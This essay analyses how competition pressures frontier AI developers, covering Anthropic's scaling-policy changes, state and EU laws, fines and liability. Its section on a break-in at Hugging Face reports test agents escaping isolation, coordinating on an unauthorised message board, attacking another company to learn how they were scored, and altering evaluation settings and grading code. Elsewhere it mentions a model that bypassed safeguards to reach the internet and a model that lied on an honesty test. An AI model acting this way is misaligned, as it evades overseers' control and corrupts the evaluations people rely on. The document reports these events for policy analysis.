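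The US government also mostly pushes developers towards speed. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, with China as the main rival. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal rules on safety testing. Governments are also large customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* describes how Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

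### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A developer can sincerely want more caution and still race ahead. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each company's favorite outcome, though, is to race while the other slows down, and its least favorite is to slow down while the other races. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by racing, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that both sides can enforce would solve it.

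Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety rules, doubts that AI fits this model. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A company that would rather race than join a shared slowdown, because racing is its only way to catch up, has no reason to sign an agreement. It would slow down only if somebody outside the industry forced it to.

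### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic nevertheless set a limit for itself in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first safety framework (a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk). The policy matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards they would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have those safeguards ready in time. This was close to what Rasmussen wanted, because it marked the boundary of acceptable performance before anyone reached it. It also made stopping the default, as the Navy did when it kept submarines out of deep water until it had recertified them.

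Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Anthropic also loosened some details early on, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late, and explained that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Like the longer greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines, each change was small and had a reason, though Anthropic announced its changes.

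On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment altogether. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that stopping would not help anyone.

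Karnofsky gives a more practical reason. The next level of safeguards would have meant protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years. If Anthropic declared that a model had capabilities requiring those safeguards, it could do itself great commercial damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked those capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

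Anthropic both made the measurements and faced the penalty for a bad result, which made honest measurement harder. It could reduce that penalty or give the measuring to someone with nothing to lose from a bad result. The new policy mainly reduces the penalty, though it also moves towards outside review.

Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that its models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that stopped work in this zone would seem to be crying wolf. But NASA was in much the same zone before the Challenger disaster, when it asked a contractor to prove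 that flying was unsafe, although it had no competitor that would have launched anyway.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes goals for its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them in public, but does not treat them as hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, in which it must explain whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

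Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies when a reckless rival is close behind, which is when production pressure is likely to be strongest.

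Critics saw this as the predictable end of a voluntary rule. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. The Midas Project, the watchdog whose findings she presents, also noticed that Anthropic had written a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's AI safety law, so the detailed promises never had legal force. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by failing to push for laws that would make their promises binding.

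Karnofsky agrees with his critics that no frontier company would actually pause for long because of a policy like this, and that companies cannot keep risks low without regulation. They disagree about whether the old promise did any good. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate on a publicly declared goal. He thinks they were motivated mainly by the embarrassment of missing such a goal, rather than by the threat of a pause. If he is right, the new policy keeps most of what was useful about the old one, but it relies on people continuing to find failure embarrassing.

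In an early test, Anthropic told US regulators on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model was still below the threshold. The early declaration supports Karnofsky's view that a company finds it easier to admit a danger when doing so has milder consequences. It also supports the critics, because under the new rules meeting this threshold leads to more reporting and outside review but no longer to an automatic pause.

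### When a rival goes first

Other developers had already made their promises depend on competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's risk thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that could help cause the same catastrophe, Meta's own model may no longer count as unique.

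Each clause is reasonable for one company, since holding back a model does little good if another company sells an equally dangerous one. Together, the clauses allow the least cautious developer to loosen everyone's rules. OpenAI's conditions make this harder, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Some developers have avoided their own limits without any such clause. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying models that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to coding models. In December 2025, METR found that eight of twelve companies had written conditions for halting development, but this does not show whether they would obey them.

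### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also got into the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

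The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed many people in the industry, and California later sued OpenAI over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet. He called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. The White House later endorsed similar steps in an accord with the industry. In the same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without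 permission.

On 30 November Amodei announced a delay too. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier to help develop the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

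This looks much like a post-accident safety campaign. A frightening event drew attention to a danger, and company leaders responded with promises that they could later withdraw. It is too early to tell whether the effort will fade. In the earlier illustration, a fading campaign outweighed the pressure for the first six and a half months, and less than five months have passed since the break-in. NASA did not announce its savings on the shuttle until about two and a half years after flights resumed.

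The measures may last for different lengths of time. The six-week delay ends unless Anthropic extends it in January. Embedded evaluators have already begun work, and removing them would be visible and require an explanation. The staff transfers are harder to judge. Amodei described the first group, a few dozen people, as moving indefinitely, but a company can quietly reverse a transfer when a deadline approaches, much as NASA reduced its number of inspectors.

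### Some of the restraint is real

The campaign seems more than cosmetic, because both companies gave up time on their most valuable projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay hurts a company less than developers fear, at least when the company is already near the front.

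Disclosure also has downsides. Anthropic reported incidents of its own that resembled the Hugging Face break-in but were less severe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and lists ways its reassuring conclusions could be wrong, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. The Roadmap has also produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so it could have chosen an easy goal, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance.

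### Can developers race to the top?

Amodei believes that competition can also counter the pressure to trade safety for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to win staff, customers and good publicity. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

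The spread of safety frameworks gives some support to the idea that competition for staff leads companies to adopt each other's safety practices. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025. But Meta took 17 months, and xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders. It is also easier for a company to copy the form of a practice than its substance. Competition for staff will most affect the practices that candidates can see and care about, and candidates can easily see whether a company has a safety framework but not whether the company follows it.

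Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Several safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself without human guidance. Amodei replies that his company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

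Even if the race to the top works, it raises the standards of companies that care about their reputation and does little to change those that don't. That is the argument for a legal minimum that every developer must meet. Amodei accepts this argument and wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. The race to the top and the law can help each other, since Karnofsky has found that lawmakers are more willing to require what developers already do. But companies then have a reason to keep their legally binding promises modest. Anthropic's compliance document for California defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's reading, attaches no binding safeguards to them.

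## Can binding law hold developers back?

A law can keep constraining a company after the public loses interest, because it stays in force without a new campaign. To do so, it needs a duty, a way to detect breaches, a penalty larger than what a company saves by breaching the duty, and the same rule for every competitor. A company's own promise doesn't bind its competitors. If every developer has to spend an extra month on testing, none of them loses customers by doing so, and the prisoner's dilemma largely disappears.

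A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the fine multiplied by its chance of having to pay, according to the reasoning that the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. If a regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain to deter the company. Companies also care about their reputation and staff, so in practice a smaller fine may be enough.

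### What inspections and publicity achieve

The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong, and injuries there would probably fall the next year anyway. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They did not detectably hurt employment, sales, credit ratings or firms' chances of survival, though a sample this size could miss small effects.

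*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied how publicising penalties affects workplace safety compliance. In 2009 OSHA, the federal regulator that fined BP, began to issue press releases about penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA publicised only the larger penalty, so Johnson could compare what happened near each workplace. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

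Both studies looked at injuries and routine violations, which are common enough to count. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so an inspector would have to judge a developer's defences instead, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on that kind of inspection. But publicity may work at least as well on AI developers as on factories, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, they watch each other closely, and all of them would hear about a public penalty within hours.

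### The laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

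SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. But the developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The amendments of March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats most of California's definitions, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge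 large developers for its running costs. Unlike NASA's programmes, developers cannot choose to buy less oversight, so this funding should be more secure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, with similar themes of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.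 Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission |
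| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over releases | None | None based on safety | Can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws, though the Commission has been able to do so for only four months.

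### Ten minutes of revenue

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, somewhat less than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, takes in about $95,000 a minute. California's maximum fine equals ten and a half minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation equals about half an hour. New York can also charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register, which this developer earns in less than a second. The EU's 3% comes to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

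Suppose the developer breaks a rule to release a model early and gains $137 million, equal to one day's revenue. A single fine from California would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out, because the Attorney General would have to prove at least 137 separate violations to offset the gain. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above about 9%.

However, regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. In 2023, Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's data protection law, about 1% of Meta's annual revenue, although the law allowed up to 4%. With a fine of 1%, the chance of having to pay it in the example would have to be above 27%.

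New York's legislature originally voted for fines ten times higher, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million is about five hours of revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from 2026, instead recommends fines that rise with each repeated violation and are tied to a company's global revenue, so they would remain effective as the industry grows.

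Johnson's results suggest that even a small fine can matter if people hear about it. A lawsuit by California's Attorney General would be public. But the state exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its yearly summary may contain only anonymous totals. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more willing to report, but it prevents much of the kind of publicity that worked for OSHA.

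### A break-in that nobody had to report

Both state laws are weakest at detecting violations. Neither gives officials a right to inspect a developer or test its models, so officials depend mainly on what companies and whistleblowers tell them.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in what companies must report. SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in fell outside these three because it hurt nobody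 and did little damage.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Agents that escaped OpenAI's isolation may therefore not fall under it.

NASA had a procedure for recording lost foam as an anomaly before it caused an accident, although managers came to misuse it. A developer can have a similar near miss without having to report it to California, so the state may learn about harm but not about a shrinking safety margin. New York copied California's definition of a reportable incident, so adding a second regulator protects the public less than it seems to, much as the banks' overseers added little protection when they all used the Gaussian copula. However, New York's new office can ask for more information and could use that power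 to learn about near misses.

### Telling the public or stopping the release

California's SB 53 lets a company publish its safety report at the moment it releases the model. Even if the report describes a serious danger, the state has no special power to hold the model back. New York forbids large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can complete it however dangerous its model is.

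Earlier versions of the California and New York laws went further. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier Californian proposals included a "kill switch" for certain AI systems and outside audits. The tech industry lobbied against the stronger provisions, and Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) describes how the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. New York's legislature first voted to ban any release that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text has no such ban.

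The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the model stays on the market while officials decide. Under the Navy's rule for submarines, by contrast, a delay kept the submarine out of deep water.

Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI also want outside tests before release and a single standards body, but the three differ over how much power the federal government should have.

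One argument against such an agency is that a government could abuse it. An administration with the power to block models might have threatened to use that power in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over how Claude could be used. Anthropic still wants the government to have this power, but with safeguards against misuse.

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. That is reasonable for a first law, but it makes the gap in incident reporting more serious, because near misses are some of the most useful evidence lawmakers could have.

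### Does 10^26 still mark the frontier?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This may put many of Anthropic's models outside both state laws.

Both states count the computing power used for the original training run plus that used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. Kaplan's figure already includes these later stages, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had covered only the original run, many of these models might still have crossed the threshold once the later stages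 were added. As it is, most of them are not frontier models under either law, however capable they are.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because a company counts as one if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Kaplan's wording left open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. If they did, Anthropic must publish a framework, but it need only cover those models. California does not require a release report for a model below the threshold, or an incident report if that model causes harm. The whistleblower clauses are broader and cover dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes.

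The EU's threshold covers more of these models. Kaplan wrote that many used considerably less than 10^26 operations, but a model would have to use less than 10^25 to stay below the EU's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as a systemic risk.

As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more dangerous models without reaching a fixed computing threshold. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 give the same results with about a third of the computing power. If that happened every year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 in just over two years. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, adds to the problem. New York's original act covered some distilled models, but the amended version does not mention them.

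Lawmakers have kept using computing power partly because developers can estimate it before training begins, but can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, favoring definitions that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can check. Only the legislature can adopt the changes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that in November the state also released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

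Anthropic's proposed rules would apply above 10^25 computing operations, to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with little revenue. Both state laws also impose some duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but neither sets a fine for breaking them.

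### Washington is still deciding

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Proposals include the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI. In September 2026, opponents blocked a bill that would have made government review of models mandatory. The White House has a plan to vet models and an accord with the industry, but a later administration could drop either much more easily than it could repeal a law.

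The politics may change soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders have joined calls for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump has dismissed such calls, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

Anthropic has tried to shape a federal bill both publicly and privately. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's October report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court might well struggle to recognise such a danger, since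 in Karnofsky's grey zone nobody can show that a risk is high.

In late November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Existing laws already require some risk assessment. The last two principles go well beyond those laws because they would restrict how fast a company can develop models, even if it has met every reporting duty. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

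### One federal rule or several state rules?

Much of the argument in Washington is about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, without federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. The White House asked Congress for a similar measure in March 2026.

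Companies reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules, and a single federal law would also bind every developer equally. But the states have already reduced the burden. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and both states can accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of their own. A company could then file one incident report with the federal government and send New York a copy.

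In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. For frontier AI, he would accept federal law pre-empting state law at most very narrowly, on the specific things the federal law already covers. He is more open to pre-emption on ordinary questions such as content labelling and deepfakes. Anthropic also opposes displacing state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

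A federal law could cancel SB 53 on the day it took effect, while the federal agency meant to take over oversight might still need money, staff and rules. A later administration could also enforce the federal law loosely, as happened with the rules on offshore wells. If state laws stayed in place, one hostile or underfunded agency would not leave the whole country without oversight.

### Regulators who depend on the regulated

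An overseer is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees. This can happen without bribery, as when a regulator relies on a company for expertise and information until it sees most problems as the company does.

The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee later found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Governments depend on AI developers at least as heavily as the FAA did on Boeing, since the developers hold much of the expertise and computing power that a serious test requires.

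But the FAA also shows why the power to halt a product is valuable even when the regulator is flawed. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, at great cost to Boeing. Regulators in China and Europe had grounded the plane first, which put pressure on the FAA to follow. This supports having several independent regulators and is another argument against broad pre-emption. Random inspections can also help, because a company cannot use its contacts to decide when an inspector comes.

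### Laws that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years after the proposal. New York moved faster, but its RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first voted on it in June 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in one year of those 18 months.

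Lawmakers can shorten the delay by putting general duties in the law and leaving the details to an agency. The Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act, and New York's office can write its own rules, but California's department can only make recommendations. Agencies that can change the rules need more protection from capture, since companies can lobby them repeatedly on technical details that few voters follow.

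A law may last longer than a voluntary promise, even if it takes longer to put in place. OSHA still enforces the US workplace safety law passed in 1970. Passing laws quickly matters more in AI than in most industries, though, because a rule written for human-led research may be of little use if AI soon does most of that research.

### Do the leaders want rules that hurt their rivals?

Some people also suspect that leading companies ask for regulation because it will burden their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A company with $50 million in revenue may struggle to pay for a compliance department that a company with $50 billion can easily afford.

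This charge does not fit the state laws well, since they fine only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, but two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. TechNet and two other groups opposed it unless it was amended. If large technology companies had generally expected the law to protect them from competition, their trade groups would probably have been more welcoming.

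The charge is stronger against a licence, because a company that already has a large safety team and good relations with the regulator could get approval sooner than a newcomer. Anthropic's proposed threshold is also a tenth of the one in the state laws, and its spending test would reach some companies that are trying to catch up. But fines tied to global revenue would cost Anthropic more than those companies.

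Self-interest can also lead a company to ask for too little regulation. It may want a mild federal law to override state laws that could become stricter every year. The safety advocates who criticised Anthropic's leaked draft were worried about this and objected that the draft would do too little to restrain any developer, including Anthropic.

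## Can the risk of being sued make haste expensive?

Courts can make a developer pay for carelessness even when no AI safety law covers what it did. California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but the state sued OpenAI over it under much older laws. Damages in private suits depend on the harm, so they can far exceed the fines in the new state laws. How much the threat of damages affects a release date depends on how likely a court is to award them and whether the developer could pay.

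### What a developer can be liable for

Tort law lets people claim compensation for harm that others cause them. They usually sue for negligence, which makes a company liable if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm times its size.

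Suppose a one-month delay costs a developer $1 billion, and the extra testing it allows cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The delay prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year (0.05% of $10 trillion). By Hand's formula, a developer that releases the model without the delay is negligent, because the delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

A court would not necessarily excuse an AI developer's haste just because its competitors were also hasty. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could take the same view of weak testing across the AI industry.

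Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The rule differs from negligence once a developer has done all the testing a court would expect. A negligence rule lets the developer release the model at that point and leave other people to bear the remaining risk. If it would still have to pay for any harm, it has a reason to look for precautions no court would have thought of, or to hold back a model that stays dangerous however long it is tested.

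Product liability covers harm from defective products. A product can be defective because one unit came out wrong, because a safer design was available, or because the maker gave too little warning. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, make the second argument against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Such claims make developers consider a model's features before release, as well as its test results. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but a new EU directive explicitly treats it as one if it is put on the market after 9 December 2026.

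### Lawsuits that pay for themselves

Lawyers for injured people in the United States usually work for a share of the winnings, often about a third, and earn nothing if they lose. No legislature has to fund these cases, and the defendant cannot cut their budget as NASA's programmes cut the budget for their safety staff. Injured people also have a reason to sue even after the public stops paying attention. American workers won their first major case against asbestos manufacturers in 1973. The research organisation RAND counted about 730,000 people who had filed claims by 2002, and people still file them today.

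Law firms also carry their methods from one industry to the next. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the firm representing Kentucky in a suit over AI chatbots helped lead the cases over opioids and social media addiction. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families and users, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

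A lawsuit can also make it easier to measure how carefully a developer acted, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. That evidence could make haste itself expensive. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into one week because of competition. If a jury believed this, a message telling staff to hurry would be evidence of negligence, and managers at other companies would have to think before sending one.

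Whether more liability makes products safer is less certain. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14% when its maker's liability ended, probably because owners and pilots took more care. This is a reason for caution about suits over how people use a chatbot. It has little bearing on an accident inside a developer, since Hugging Face could not have prevented the break-in by using OpenAI's models more carefully.

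### The company that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. The problem is worst for the rare, enormous harms that most worry AI safety researchers.

Suppose the developer considering the same one-month delay is worth $1 trillion and faces strict liability. If it releases the model immediately, it has a 0.1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $1 billion. Waiting reduces the expected loss to $0.5 billion. The delay would save society $5 billion in expectation, but it would save the company only $0.5 billion and cost it $1 billion, so the company releases the model immediately. The company would have to be worth more than $2 trillion for the delay to save it more than it costs.

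| Developer | Expected payments the delay avoids | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Able to pay $10 trillion, strict liability | $5 billion | Delay |
| Worth $1 trillion, strict liability | $0.5 billion | Release |
| Worth $1 trillion, strict liability, victims can prove their case half the time | $0.25 billion | Release |
| Worth $1 trillion, negligence, courts certain to require the delay | $1 billion | Either |

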